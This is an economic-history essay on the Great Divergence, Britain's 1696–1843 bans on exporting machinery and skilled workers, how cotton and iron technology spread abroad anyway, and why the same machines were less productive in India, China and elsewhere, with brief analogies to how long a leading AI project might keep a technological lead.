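Bairoch estimated that total output in Asia (without Japan), Africa and Latin America rose by about 64 percent between 1750 and 1900. Output in the countries that became rich rose more than eightfold over the same period, so the poorer regions' share of world output fell from about three quarters to 38 percent.

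In manufacturing, by contrast, production shrank in some places. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* gives Bairoch's index of industrial production per head, which sets Britain in 1900 at 100, and calls the data "far from perfect".

| Industrial production per head | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 10 | 16 | 64 | 115 |
| United States | 4 | 9 | 21 | 126 |
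| Germany | 8 | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| China | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| India | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

In 1750 Britain and India produced similar amounts of manufactured goods per person. By 1913 Britain produced more than fifty times as much per person as India. India's population grew, but not nearly enough to offset the fall in output per person, so its total manufacturing output fell by roughly half.

Cotton shows how this happened. In the 1760s England still imported more cotton cloth than it exported, and much of the imported cloth came from India. By the 1850s Britain was exporting cloth to India. Machines had made British yarn and cloth cheap, and falling shipping costs meant they could be sold in places where hand spinners and weavers had not faced such competition before. Poorer countries came to specialise in crops and raw materials, which they traded to industrial countries for manufactured goods.

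Technology also helped a few states conquer others. Steam gunboats could travel upriver, quinine protected soldiers from malaria, and modern rifles and machine guns let small forces defeat much larger ones. Between about 1880 and 1914, seven European states divided nearly all of Africa among themselves, leaving only Ethiopia and Liberia independent. Ethiopia stayed independent partly because it had bought modern rifles, which it used to defeat an Italian army in 1896.

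But the industrial revolution can't explain the largest conquest, that of India. The East India Company won control of Bengal in 1757 and most of India by about 1820, before steam power had much effect on war. It fought largely with Indian soldiers, and better organisation, money and local alliances mattered a great deal, as they had for Cortés in Mexico.

Calculations from Maddison's data put the whole British Empire at about 24 percent of world output in 1870, and half of that output came from India. By 1913 the empire covered more territory, but its share had fallen to about 20 percent. Even with its colonies, Britain held no larger a share of the world economy than the United States does today at market exchange rates.

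The Great Divergence is the strongest historical evidence that technological leads can concentrate wealth and power. For more than a century, countries with a minority of the world's people made most of its goods and ruled much of its territory, and most other countries could do little to stop them. But the leading countries never acted together for long. Britain's techniques spread to Germany and the United States, which overtook Britain, and the leading countries fought two world wars against one another. Part of their gain also came from settlers taking land from the people of North America and Australia, so technology explains only some of it. Hanson's count of descendants, which makes the gains from industry look moderate, leaves out most of this concentration of wealth and power.

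### How industry spread to poorer countries

The number of industrial countries kept growing. In Grübler's classification, England was the only industrial core until about 1820, and Belgium joined it in the age of steam. From the mid-nineteenth century the core also included Germany, the United States and France. By the late twentieth century it covered most rich countries, including Japan.

Bénétrix, O'Rourke and Williamson, in *The Spread of Manufacturing to the Periphery 1870-2007*, trace the growth of industry outside the leading industrial countries, in Latin America, Asia, Africa, the Middle East and the poorer parts of Europe. Rapid industrial growth there began in a few places in the late nineteenth century and was strongest between 1950 and 1973, when many governments were using tariffs and other barriers to replace imports with domestic goods. Between 1920 and 1990, manufacturing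 output per head tended to grow faster in less industrialised countries than in more industrialised ones. The researchers call this catch-up "unconditional" because it appears without adjusting for differences in schooling, institutions or policy.

This is good evidence that industrial techniques eventually spread widely, but the spread took a long time to change countries' shares of world production. A country that starts with very few factories can grow quickly for decades and still account for little of world production. According to ITIF's *New Study Finds US Share of Global Manufacturing Fall to 11 Percent* (2025), rich countries still had 75 percent of industrial output in the early 2000s. Shares of total output changed even less. Bairoch estimates that the poorer regions produced about 28 percent of the world total in both 1950 and 1990.

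The big change came after general catch-up had ended, and most of it happened in China, whose share of world manufacturing nearly tripled between 2005 and 2024. India, with about as many people, still has only 2.9 percent. The old leaders' share can therefore fall because one very large follower has caught up, even if most poor countries have not.

Donald Cardwell, a historian of technology, observed that no country stays highly inventive for more than a historically short time. The historian Joel Mokyr named this "Cardwell's law" and argues that vested interests explain it. People who have invested in the current technology, as owners of machines or as workers with particular skills, stand to lose from the next one. As they become richer and better organised, they persuade governments to protect them with regulations, bans and restrictions on who may practise a trade. Invention slows down,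 and another country with weaker vested interests takes the lead.

Britain's history fits this pattern reasonably well, but "short" is vague enough to make the law hard to refute. The United States has been among the most inventive countries for well over a century. The law is also about invention, so it doesn't predict when a country will lose its share of output.

Mokyr's explanation of Cardwell's law assumes that invention can move elsewhere. He thinks Europe kept progressing partly because it was divided into competing states, so a ruler who blocked a new technique risked falling behind a neighbour. If one country dominated all the others, its vested interests could suppress new technology everywhere, and no new leader would emerge. Cardwell's law is therefore a much stronger reason to expect turnover among rivals than to expect an already dominant actor to lose its position.

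### What Britain would have lost without trade

Britain's lead made it increasingly dependent on other countries. Clark and colleagues estimate how much worse off Britain would have been without foreign trade in the 1760s (when their data cover only England) and in the 1850s. Their model divides the world into Britain, North America with the Caribbean, and everywhere else. Each region uses land, labour and capital to produce goods in up to eight sectors, including cotton, coal, iron and food. To remove a trading partner, the researchers shrink its land, workforce and capital to a twentieth of their real size, then work out how British prices and production would adjust.

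| Effect on Britain | 1760s | 1850s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of welfare without North America | Under 2% | 1.6–3.6% |
| Loss of welfare without the rest of the world | 1.7% | Over 10% |
| Loss of welfare without either | Under 4% | 27.5% |
| Change in cotton output without either | Up by a quarter | Down by almost three fifths |

Welfare here means how well off people are, given what they can buy. In the 1850s, losing both trading partners would have reduced Britain's welfare far more than the two separate losses added together, because each could partly replace the other. When the American Civil War cut off cotton from the southern states in the early 1860s, India, Egypt and Brazil sent Britain much more, although British mills still suffered.

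The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argues that raw materials from the New World help explain why Britain industrialised and China did not. Removing North America from the model causes only a small loss, which counts against the idea that British living standards depended on that region. This result can't settle whether American cotton encouraged British invention, because the model takes British technology as given.

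Britain became more dependent on trade for two reasons. Its technology improved unevenly, with cotton far ahead of farming, so it gained more by selling cloth and buying food. Its population also grew on a fixed amount of land. Starting from the economy of the 1760s, Clark and colleagues find that uneven technical progress alone would have raised the cost of losing trade from 3.3 percent to 9.4 percent. Growth in population and capital alone would have raised it to 18.3 percent, and uneven progress combined with that growth would have raised it to about a third. If every sector had improved at the same rate, with no growth in population or capital, the cost would hardly have changed. A country that leads in only some industries would therefore lose more from isolation than one that leads by the same margin in all of them.

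Earlier estimates were much lower. Knick Harley thought self-sufficiency in 1860 would have cost Britain only about 6 percent of its income. Clark and colleagues can get 6.7 percent, but only by assuming that British and foreign products in the largest sector, which includes most services, were almost interchangeable. They reject that assumption because little of the sector's output crossed borders. Under other generous assumptions about how easily Britain could replace foreign goods, the loss is still 15 to 20 percent. The true loss could be higher than 27.5 percent, because the model leaves out the effects of trade on investment and invention.

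At its slow pre-1870 growth rate, Britain would have needed about 67 years to recover from a loss of 27.5 percent. If output doubled every year, as in Davidson's faster scenarios, the same recovery would take less than six months. The historical loss from isolation would therefore be a weak deterrent to a country growing that fast, provided it could make everything it used to import.

That condition is hard to meet. Britain could have grown more of its own food, but it couldn't grow cotton, so without imports its most advanced industry would have disappeared. That industry also made about 60 percent of its sales abroad. The other countries, with more than 90 percent of world output, could have kept trading with one another.

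If Britain had isolated itself to protect its technological lead, the losses within the country would also have been very unequal. Without trade in the 1850s, real wages and profits would have fallen by more than a third, hurting workers and factory owners, while landlords would have gained from the scarcity of food.

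## Britain's attempt to keep its machines and workers at home

Britain tried to keep its production methods to itself while still trading abroad. From 1696 Parliament banned the export of one kind of machine after another, though manufacturers could still sell the finished goods overseas. Until 1824 skilled workers could not legally take their trades to another country either. The last bans ended in 1843. By then France, Belgium, the German states and the United States all had mechanised cotton mills, so the laws had failed to keep the technology in Britain. It is much harder to tell whether they slowed its spread.

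### What the laws banned

Adam Smith sets out the penalties up to 1774 in Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations*. The historian David Jeremy lists the later Acts in *Damming the Flood* (1977).

| Act | What it banned | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1696 | Exporting frames for knitting stockings and gloves | Loss of the machine and £40 |
| 1719 | Enticing skilled workers abroad | Up to £100 and three months in prison for a first offence |
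| 1750 | The same | £500 per worker and a year in prison, then £1,000 and two years |
| 1774 | Exporting tools used to make cotton, linen, wool or silk | Loss of the tools and £200, plus £200 from a ship's captain who knew |
| 1781–1786 | Further textile machinery, then equipment for metalworking, paper, glass, pottery and leather | Various |
| 1799 | Enticing coal miners abroad | As for other skilled workers |

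The recruiter's fine of £500 was about twenty years' wages for a spinner, who earned 8 to 10 shillings a week. A worker who had already left had six months to come home after an official warning. Those who didn't return lost the right to inherit or buy land in Britain and became aliens. Smith thought the manufacturers behind these laws wanted a monopoly of "the ingenuity of all their countrymen".

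In 1824 a parliamentary committee reported that it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to stop determined workers from leaving, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Parliament repealed the emigration ban that year but put off a decision on machinery. In 1825 a second committee suggested that the government in the meantime permit machinery exports that would not harm British trade. William Huskisson, who ran the Board of Trade, told the Commons that he had already allowed hydraulic presses and some other machines to be exported, though this was "perhaps not strictly legal" (Hansard).

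A system of licences grew out of this, and by 1843 it covered cotton and woollen machinery but not machines for flax. William Gladstone, by then the minister responsible, proposed ending the remaining restrictions, and the Commons backed him by 96 votes to 18. The change became law as one clause of a general customs bill.

### How the technology got out

Most of the technology left Britain as knowledge that workers took with them. Cotton technology reached France and the United States mainly through migrant artisans, as Jeremy found in *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*. The best known is Samuel Slater, who served his apprenticeship in Derbyshire under a partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water frame spun cotton by water power. Slater sailed for America in 1789, and by the end of 1790 he had Arkwright-type machines, built largely from memory, running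 in Pawtucket, Rhode Island.

William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, settled in what is now Belgium in 1799 and built machines for spinning wool. His sons Charles James and John opened a foundry and machine factory at Seraing in 1817, according to Inventing Europe's *Puddling Europe*. The Cockerills undermined the policy more than Slater's one mill could, because they sold machines to anyone who wanted to start a mill.

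Foreign governments and businesses paid to obtain British workers and machines. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how John Holker, a Catholic exile from near Manchester, spent decades recruiting English workers and collecting samples and tools for the French government. John Harris's *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* shows that France went on obtaining British workers and machines throughout the eighteenth century despite the 1719 Act. In the 1780s the French state was paying the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders, and one mill owner in Toulouse hired twelve engineers from Britain, according to Juhász's *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2014). Americans founded societies to attract skilled immigrants. Doron Ben-Atar argues in *Trade Secrets* (2004) that American leaders encouraged this traffic while their country officially respected inventors'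 rights.

Emigrants had to swear to customs at the ports what their trade was, so a skilled worker who was willing to lie could leave. Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler, reached Boston with his tools. When American officers asked him about the oath, he said that a false oath is the fault of whoever imposes it. They laughed and wrote down his answer.

Machines left Britain too, usually in pieces. Joseph Brotherton, a member of Parliament, said in 1843 that £500,000 worth had left legally in the past year and guessed that smugglers had taken out twice as much. He wanted the export restrictions repealed, so his guess may be high. French customs helped the smugglers by charging a 35 percent duty on English machines that had left Britain legally while readily admitting machines whose owners swore they were contraband.

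Foreigners could also learn about British technology openly. To obtain a patent, an inventor had to file a description clear enough for another machinist to follow. The reformer Joseph Hume pointed out in the 1824 debate (Hansard's *Artizans machinery combination laws*) that any foreigner could buy a copy. Swedish, French and Prussian experts also toured British ironworks and wrote down what they saw.

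### Why enforcement failed

The job of British customs officers was to tax imports. They did not open every parcel leaving the country, and Gladstone thought Britain would never pay for enough officers to do so. Officers could still seize smuggled imports after they had landed, but they could not seize smuggled exports once the ship had sailed.

The officers who did look for banned machines had trouble telling them from permitted ones. If they seized part of a machine, nobody else wanted it, so the owner could buy it back for next to nothing and ship it again. One witness claimed he could export Edinburgh Castle this way. Traders could also insure against seizure, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on Jeremy's research. By the 1840s the list of banned articles was out of date, covering old, clumsy machines while some of the best new ones were legal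 to export.

Parliament could have enforced the export ban more strictly. Charles Hindley, the MP for the cotton town of Ashton, proposed that machine makers register everything they built, since their workers and neighbours always knew when an order was for export. Parliament never tried this, which would have meant policing one of Britain's most successful industries on behalf of its domestic customers.

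The emigration ban also kept some skilled workers from returning to Britain. Huskisson knew of British masters and workmen in France who would have come home when trade was bad but believed that the law would punish them.

### Who wanted the bans

Mill owners gained from the ban on exporting machines if it left foreign mills with worse ones, but machine makers lost sales. In the 1820s many manufacturers petitioned to keep the ban. Hindley gave their best argument in 1843, that people who ran the machines had thought of many of the improvements and the makers were now selling that experience to competitors. But the mill owners were exporting yarn, which German weavers turned into cloth that competed with British cloth. Gladstone told them that any principle that banned machine exports would also ban yarn exports.

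By then most mill owners had stopped opposing repeal. The free trader Richard Cobden said that a few years earlier they would have risen "as one man" against it, but that every large town on the Continent now had English artisans teaching the latest methods. Several of the remaining opponents objected mainly to the timing, because Parliament was exposing manufacturers to foreign competition while the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, kept British food expensive.

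British machine makers now had a competitor in Belgium, whose machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though 1838 was a year of unusual speculation. Lancashire firms told Gladstone that free export would bring them £300,000 of orders, but that under the ban they would get a tenth of that, much of it for single machines that foreigners meant to copy. In Zurich, manufacturers had given up building cotton machinery once Britain relaxed its rules, because they could not compete with Lancashire. So in its last years the ban was probably helping foreign machine makers, even if it still hurt foreign mills.

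Gladstone also calculated how little the export ban hurt foreign mills. A Belgian machine cost 20 to 30 percent more than a British one, but carriage and import duty would use up most of that difference, so repeal would make machines only 5 to 10 percent cheaper for a foreign mill. Opponents of repeal had themselves estimated that machinery made up at most 5 percent of the value of the goods. The saving would therefore be between 0.25 and 0.5 percent of the price of the cloth. Even when foreign mills had paid 50 percent extra for smuggled machines, their handicap by the same method was about 2.5 percent.

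This figure includes only the price of machines, and a mill that stands idle because it has no mechanic loses far more than 2.5 percent. In 1826 another member, Edward Littleton, said that the copies abroad were all imperfect and needed British workmen to repair them (Hansard).

### How long the delays were

The table gives the year each technology was first in working use and roughly when it became common. The numbers in brackets are the years since the technology's first commercial use in Britain, which was in 1771 for Arkwright's cotton mill, 1776 for James Watt's steam engine and 1709 for iron smelted with coke, a fuel made from coal.

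| | France | Belgium | German states | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotton spinning, first use | By 1785 (14) | About 1800 (29) | 1784 (13) | 1790 (19) |
| Cotton spinning, common | 1806–1815 (about 40) | 1806–1815 (about 40) | 1830s, earlier in Saxony (about 60) | 1810s–1820s (about 50) |
| Watt engine, first use | 1781 (5) | – | 1785 (9) | 1801 (25) |
| Steam engines, common | 1830s–1840s (about 65) | 1830s (about 60) | 1840s–1850s (about 75) | 1830s–1850s (about 70) |
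| Coke iron, first use | 1785 (76) | 1823 (114) | 1796 (87) | 1835 (126) |
| Coke iron, common | 1850s (about 145) | 1830s (about 125) | 1850s–1860s (about 150) | 1870s (about 165) |

The periods of common use are judgements and could easily be wrong by ten years. Belgian mines also had the older Newcomen engine by the early 1720s, about a decade after Britain.

Cotton machines and steam engines were first used abroad quickly, but took decades to become common there. France had cotton machines by 1785, but in 1790 it had an estimated 900 spinning jennies (small hand-powered machines), compared with Britain's 18,000, and four mills with water frames, compared with Britain's 150. The United States was still a minor producer of cotton textiles around 1800 but had the world's second-largest industry by mid-century, according to Rosenbloom.

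Cotton machinery spread faster than steam engines, even though by the 1820s Britain was openly exporting steam engines while still banning exports of cotton machinery. The comparison is loose, because cotton machines were cheap (a jenny cost about 70 shillings) and a steam engine was a poor investment where coal was expensive. But it suggests that cost and usefulness affected how fast machines spread more than the bans did.

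Coke iron is even better evidence of this. Even within Britain, coke smelting took about half a century to be widely adopted. Fremdling (2002), in *Foreign Trade-Transfer-Adaptation*, shows that continental experts knew the British methods well but chose to adopt only some of them. They admired British casting, which was useful for cannon and engine cylinders. But they thought coke iron made poor wrought iron, the tougher kind that smiths could shape, and their own regions still had enough wood for charcoal. France hired William Wilkinson, from a family of English ironmasters, to set up coke smelting at Le Creusot, but the works failed. Prussia also took his advice, moved in smaller steps and succeeded in Upper Silesia.

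Fremdling therefore considers industrial espionage, the subject of Harris's book, a distraction from the economics. He is probably right about iron. But cotton spinning depended more on skill gained through practice, and the French evidently thought English cotton workers were worth a great deal of money and trouble.

### What nobody can know about the bans

Nobody can say how much faster the technology would have spread without the laws, because they applied to every foreign country, so none can serve as a comparison. The laws can't have held back the first French or German cotton mill by more than the full delay of about fourteen years, and part of that delay would have happened without them.

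Juhász regards the bans as a real barrier to wide use, because French spinners could get blueprints and a few experts but not the many experienced workers they needed. According to an American Economic Association article (2017) on her work, Britain kept most of its engineers and skilled workers at home in this period. Cobden found English artisans all over the Continent in 1843, but emigration had been legal for nearly two decades by then, so the two accounts can both be true.

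But Juhász's main result is that the regions of the French Empire that gained the most protection from British goods during the Napoleonic Wars expanded mechanised spinning the most. France's blockade kept those goods out of the north much better than out of the south. It made British machines no easier to get, so competition from British yarn must have been largely what held the northern mills back. Before the blockade, British yarn cost half as much as French yarn. Robert Allen's explanation is that French labour was too cheap for the machines to be profitable. Protection may also matter less elsewhere. Davis and Irwin (2026), in *Trade disruptions and early US industrialization*, find that on balance the loss of imports between 1807 and 1815 did not accelerate American industry.

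*The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, a 2016 post on the economic history blog Pseudoerasmus, questions whether the bans held France back at all, since New England faced the same laws and arguably overtook Lancashire in technology. Ring spinning, an American advance of the late 1820s, supports this, but the post's other example, the fully automatic loom, came half a century after the bans were repealed. British mechanics could also move to New England without learning a new language, an advantage France lacked.

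### Do economies leak more than projects?

The British record gives some support to Kokotajlo's claim that whole economies leak more than single AI projects. Knowledge of the technology was spread across hundreds of mills and many thousands of workers, and a whole industry made its living selling the machines. Jeremy concludes that the greatest barrier to the spread of cotton technology was secretiveness, which persisted in the British industry long after the bans had gone, so firms' own secrecy apparently slowed the spread more than Acts of Parliament did.

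The chance that a secret leaks depends heavily on how many people know it, even if each person has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing it on in any year, independently of the others.

| People who know the secret | Chance it holds for 0.3 years | For 1 year | For 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 100,000 | Practically none | Practically none | Practically none |

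A project of 1,000 people would probably lose its secret within three years but might well keep it for 0.3 years, the shortest lead that Kokotajlo thinks could be enough. His argument therefore depends on the secret being held by a project, the project being small, and the race being short.

Slater's case is a reason not to rely on this too heavily. He learned the whole system inside one firm and took it with him without any drawings. A firm also has weaker powers than a state, which can search ships and imprison recruiters. But a leak did not give the follower a working industry. Twenty years after Arkwright's first mill, France had the designs, the machines and dozens of British mechanics, yet it had only four water-frame mills.

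## Why the same machines produced less in other countries

By 1900 a businessman in Bombay could easily buy the British textile machinery that French mill owners had struggled to get in the 1780s. British machine makers sold complete mills abroad, sent mechanics to assemble them and supplied skilled workers to train the local staff. *Technology in the Great Divergence* (Clark and Feenstra, 2003) reports that in 1906 sending a ton of cotton goods thirty miles by rail from Manchester to Liverpool cost 8 shillings, and shipping it the 7,250 miles from Liverpool to Bombay cost only 30. In nine sample years between 1890 and 1914, the Lancashire firm Platt took more orders for one type of spinning machine from Russia (131) than from England (110). India and Japan placed 66 each.

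Yet in 1911 Britain still had 40 percent of the world's factory spindles and 81 percent of net exports of cotton yarn and cloth, even though its hourly wages were more than six times India's. Most of its customers had machines and cheap labour but couldn't undersell it.

### Clark's cotton mills

In *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*, Clark (1987) compared cotton mills around 1910, mostly using reports by American trade officials who had visited them. He calculated what it would cost each country to turn cotton into cloth if it staffed its machines as the British did. Machinery and coal usually cost more abroad, but wages made up 62 percent of British costs, so cheap labour should have easily outweighed this. Chinese mills should have had about half of Britain's costs and earned 22 percent a year on their capital, compared with 8 percent in Britain. At those rates, $1 million would have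 grown in twenty years to $54 million in Shanghai and less than $5 million in Lancashire. Chinese mills were profitable, but their actual returns were far below 22 percent.

Clark then measured how much machinery each worker tended in twenty countries and regions. His unit is the loom-equivalent, which counts a spindle as about a hundredth of a loom because a spindle needed roughly a hundredth as much labour in Britain.

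| | Weekly wage | Loom-equivalents per worker | Cost with British staffing (England = 1) | Cost with actual staffing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New England | $8.80 | 2.97 | 1.59 | 1.25 |
| England | $5.00 | 2.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Germany | $3.80 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| France | $3.70 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 1.33 |
| Italy | $2.40 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| Japan | $0.80 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| India | $0.78 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
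| China | $0.54 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

A New England mill worker tended about six times as much machinery as a worker in China, India or Japan. When costs are calculated using the number of workers actually employed per machine, most low-wage countries lose their cost advantage over England. India, China and Japan keep theirs, Japan because its mills ran day and night. These three were also the only low-wage countries that competed with Britain in open markets.

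Machines in low-wage countries mostly produced less, even though mills there used more workers per machine. Chinese spindles turned out about 20 percent less yarn an hour than English ones, and Chinese looms a third less cloth. Low wages can make it worthwhile to hire extra workers to get more out of expensive machines, but Clark calculates that even if Chinese mills had got 15 percent more from each machine, this would have justified only about a seventh of their extra workers. Despite low pay, wages came to 38 percent of Chinese mills' costs on his figures, so halving a mill's staff would have cut its costs by nearly a fifth.

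Poor cotton makes weak threads that break and need mending, but it doesn't explain the gap, because mills in low-wage countries were just as overstaffed at tasks where threads rarely broke, such as taking full spools off the machines. Old equipment and bad managers don't explain it either, because most of these mills used the same British machines, and 27 of Bombay's 55 mill managers in 1895 were British. Inexperience also fails as an explanation. The industry in the American South grew by over 9 percent a year from 1890 to 1910, hiring hill farmers who had never seen a factory, yet its workers each tended more machinery than English workers did.

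Clark's best evidence that the workers were capable comes from migrants. Poles, Portuguese, Greeks and Italians made up 28 percent of the workforce in the northern American mills, the most efficient in his sample. Mills in their home countries needed three to six times as many workers per machine. The migrants may have been unusually energetic, but Portuguese workers who went to Brazil showed no such improvement.

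The remaining explanation is something about the place itself. One visitor to a Bombay mill watched two spinning frames for three minutes without seeing a thread break, but the workers refused to take on more machines, partly because other people needed the jobs. Union strength can't be the whole explanation, because disputes arose at very different levels of staffing. Indian weavers resisted a second loom, while British weavers already ran four and resisted six. Clark attributes the differences to local culture but admits that his sources don't show which aspects of it mattered.

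### Railways, and Mokyr's objections

Clark and Feenstra found a similar gap on the railways. They valued each country's freight and passenger traffic around 1914 at common prices and divided the total by the number of workers. An American railway worker produced $1,743 a year, a British one $898 and an Indian one $297. Indian output per worker was this low even though India had bought most of its equipment from Britain and put Europeans or Anglo-Indians in almost all the skilled and supervisory jobs.

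In a comment printed with the paper, Joel Mokyr calls the unexplained ingredient "factor C", after Clark. He points out that the paper's measure of overall efficiency puts China's railways slightly ahead of Sweden's. The measure combines output per worker with output per mile of track, so a thinly populated country scores lower because its trains have less to carry. Sweden is well ahead on output per worker alone.

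Mokyr himself suggests that the cause was tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that nobody can fully write down and that people learn from one another. British managers could bring the rulebook to India, but thousands of station staff and labourers still had to learn how to work by it. He also thinks schools matter, more because they train children to be punctual and follow instructions than because of what they teach. In 1950, Indian workers had an average of 1.4 years of schooling, compared with about 11 in Britain and the United States.

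The migrants who did so well in New England had probably had little more schooling than the people they left behind, which is a problem for the part of this argument about schools. Mokyr accepts that migrants don't take factor C with them, and infers that it lies in institutions, which affect how hard people are willing to work and how honest managers are. Tacit knowledge explains the migrants' success better than schooling does, because newcomers to a New England mill could learn from the experienced workers beside them.

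### Machines designed for expensive labour

Allen argues that inventors mostly worked in countries with high wages and cheap capital, so they designed machines that saved labour. A machine that costs £100 a year and does the work of three people saves money if each worker earns £50 a year, but loses money if each earns £20. A firm in a poor country could therefore be right not to buy the machine, even if it knew everything about it.

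Allen's argument fits France in the 1780s and the automatic loom, which only North America, with the highest wages in Clark's sample, had adopted widely by 1910. It fits ordinary cotton mills in 1910 less well. Indian mills would have been far more profitable than British ones if they had needed only as many workers, so low wages alone didn't make the machines a bad investment. Poor countries didn't always pay more for capital either. Clark and Feenstra found no clear link between a country's income and the interest on its government bonds between 1900 and 1914. Allen's argument therefore better explains why a country would not buy a machine than why it would need four times as many people to run it.

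### Protection and practice in France

A mill may also need years of practice to become efficient, and foreign competition can close it before then. This is the infant-industry argument for protecting new industries from imports. Juhász's study of French spinning during the Napoleonic Wars of 1803–1815 is an unusually good test of this argument, because which regions gained protection depended on the routes that British goods took. Officials could not have picked the places most likely to succeed.

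The better-protected regions kept their gains after the wars. Regions with more spinning capacity in 1815 still had more mechanised spinning decades later, and their firms produced more per worker. In 1850 France and Belgium, which had been inside the blockade, had larger spinning industries than continental countries that had not been protected. The more mechanised regions also had higher industrial output per head into the second half of the century, but Juhász finds no advantage after that.

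A comparison between regions can't show how much France as a whole gained, since some northern mills may have expanded at the expense of southern ones. Protection didn't make France as productive as Britain. Pseudoerasmus notes that French cotton spinning was still backward around 1860, with hand-powered machines surviving longer than in Britain, and suspects that continued protection after 1815 was partly to blame. By 1910, with almost a century more practice than in 1815, French workers still tended only about half as much machinery as English ones.

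Juhász says that the argument applies only to countries behind the technological frontier, and that multinational companies now make it much easier to move technology and people.

### Technical books in Japanese

A country's absorptive capacity is the skills, institutions and suppliers that let it use foreign technology productively. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, study whether people can read about the technology in their own language, which is one part of this capacity. They searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84 percent of technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic.

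Japanese readers were hardly better off, and translators had no words for many of the things they needed to describe. In 1866 Fukuzawa Yukichi coined the word *denshin* (telegraph) from the characters for "electric" and "message". The government paid for dictionaries so that translators would all use the same words. It also employed at least 74 percent of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885. Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations, because rivals could paraphrase them. The national library's collection of technical books in Japanese grew from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890.

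To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues estimated which industries had most to learn from British inventions. They used 460 English manuals to measure how closely each industry's vocabulary matched that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. The measure, cosine similarity, is 0 when two texts share no words and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, and lead was among the lowest, at 0.007.

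Between the early 1880s and the late 1900s, the industries with more to learn grew faster in Japan. Industries that scored one standard deviation higher had export growth 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity growth 1.2 points faster. The timing also fits. From 1875 to 1880, the high-scoring industries grew more slowly than the others. The relationship turned positive around 1890 and was clearly positive by 1895. Japan had opened to trade in 1858 and completed many of its main reforms by 1875, so neither change alone explains the delay.

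The comparison with other countries is less convincing. In countries that spoke one of the four main technical languages, the researchers' estimates, added together, imply that a score one standard deviation higher raised export growth by less than 1 point a year. In the remaining countries, it lowered growth by about 7 points. Access to books may therefore have helped countries avoid falling behind, but it doesn't explain why Japan did so much better than France or Germany on this measure. The researchers attribute that difference to Japan having more left to learn.

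Japan was also producing more people who could read the books. The share of boys in school rose from 40 percent in 1874 to 91 percent in 1890, and the government hired 2,400 foreigners as teachers and advisers. The effects of the books and these policies can't be separated by timing. Juhász and colleagues conclude only that technical literature was necessary, and they cite China as a country where it was not enough. China had about 1,000 technical books in 1950 and over 30,000 by the early 1960s, but its growth didn't pick up until after 1976.

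### How Japanese cotton spinners overtook Lancashire

Japan's first cotton mill shows how hard it was to start without these books. A regional lord came across an English book on cotton spinning and had it translated into Dutch, which his technical adviser could read. The translation took a year, and the mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord had hired the adviser.

The early mills were unsuccessful. This one and the next four had all closed by 1900, according to data for *Spinning Tales about Japanese Cotton Spinning*. Braguinsky and Hounshell argue there that earlier historians exaggerated how easily the best methods spread by imitation. They give more credit to competition, which moved machines and other assets to different owners.

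The Japanese mills that survived changed how they used British equipment. An equipped mill cost almost twice as much per spindle in Japan as in England, so owners ran it day and night, for about 6,500 hours a year compared with 2,775 in England. They recruited young women, housed and fed them in dormitories, and expected them to leave when they married. They saved money by mixing cheap short-fibred Indian cotton with American cotton. This made the yarn weaker, but it was good enough for the many hand weavers in China. Large mills trained their male workers with translations of Platt's catalogues and instructions. In the 1890s, mills with at least one university-trained engineer had more spindles and higher productivity than those without.

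The choice of machine mattered too. Spinners could use a mule, which needed highly skilled operators, or a ring frame, which was easier to run. Saxonhouse and Wright (2010), in *National Leadership and Competing Technological Paradigms*, used the records of British firms that supplied nearly 90 percent of world trade in spinning machinery to follow both methods from 1878 to 1933. They found that the two coexisted and kept improving, through better organisation and skills as well as better machines. Productivity differed more between countries with mules than with rings. Japan chose rings, so its workers had less to learn. Lancashire had less reason to change because it already had experienced mule spinners.

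By 1910 Japan's spindles produced 96 percent as much an hour as Britain's, and its looms 98 percent, but Japan needed almost four times as many workers per machine. Better technical knowledge can explain the high output per machine, but not the extra workers. Over the next thirty years Japan reduced its need for labour, while Bombay, which also bought its machinery from England, hardly changed.

| Output per worker in cotton mills (1905–09 = 100) | 1915–19 | 1925–29 | 1935–39 |
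| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bombay | 99 | 91 | 106 |
| Japan | 135 | 180 | 281 |

Bombay's mill managers set off a huge strike in 1928 when they tried to give each worker more machines. By then, Japanese competition had wiped out most of the mills' profits. In 1933, Japan passed Britain as the largest exporter of cotton cloth.

Japan's rise is difficult to reconcile with Clark's cultural explanation, at least if culture means something that takes generations to change. In 1910 Japanese workers tended about as little machinery as Indian ones, yet Japanese output per worker nearly tripled in thirty years. Firms or governments could apparently change whatever had kept it low.

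Japan may have overtaken Britain in exports without matching its productivity. Applying the growth in the table to Clark's figures for 1910 suggests that Japanese workers in the late 1930s produced perhaps 60 to 70 percent as much as English workers had in 1910. The estimate is very rough because the sources measure output differently. Even so, low wages probably accounted for part of Japan's advantage.

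### How knowledge can spread while incomes diverge

Having access to a technology is different from being able to use it well. Mokyr gives the example of a bicycle, which takes different knowledge to design, repair and ride. By 1910 cotton machinery was available almost everywhere, but the capacity to use it varied several-fold. Comin and Mestieri also find, across many technologies, that poor countries are adopting new ones sooner than they used to but falling further behind in how much they use them.

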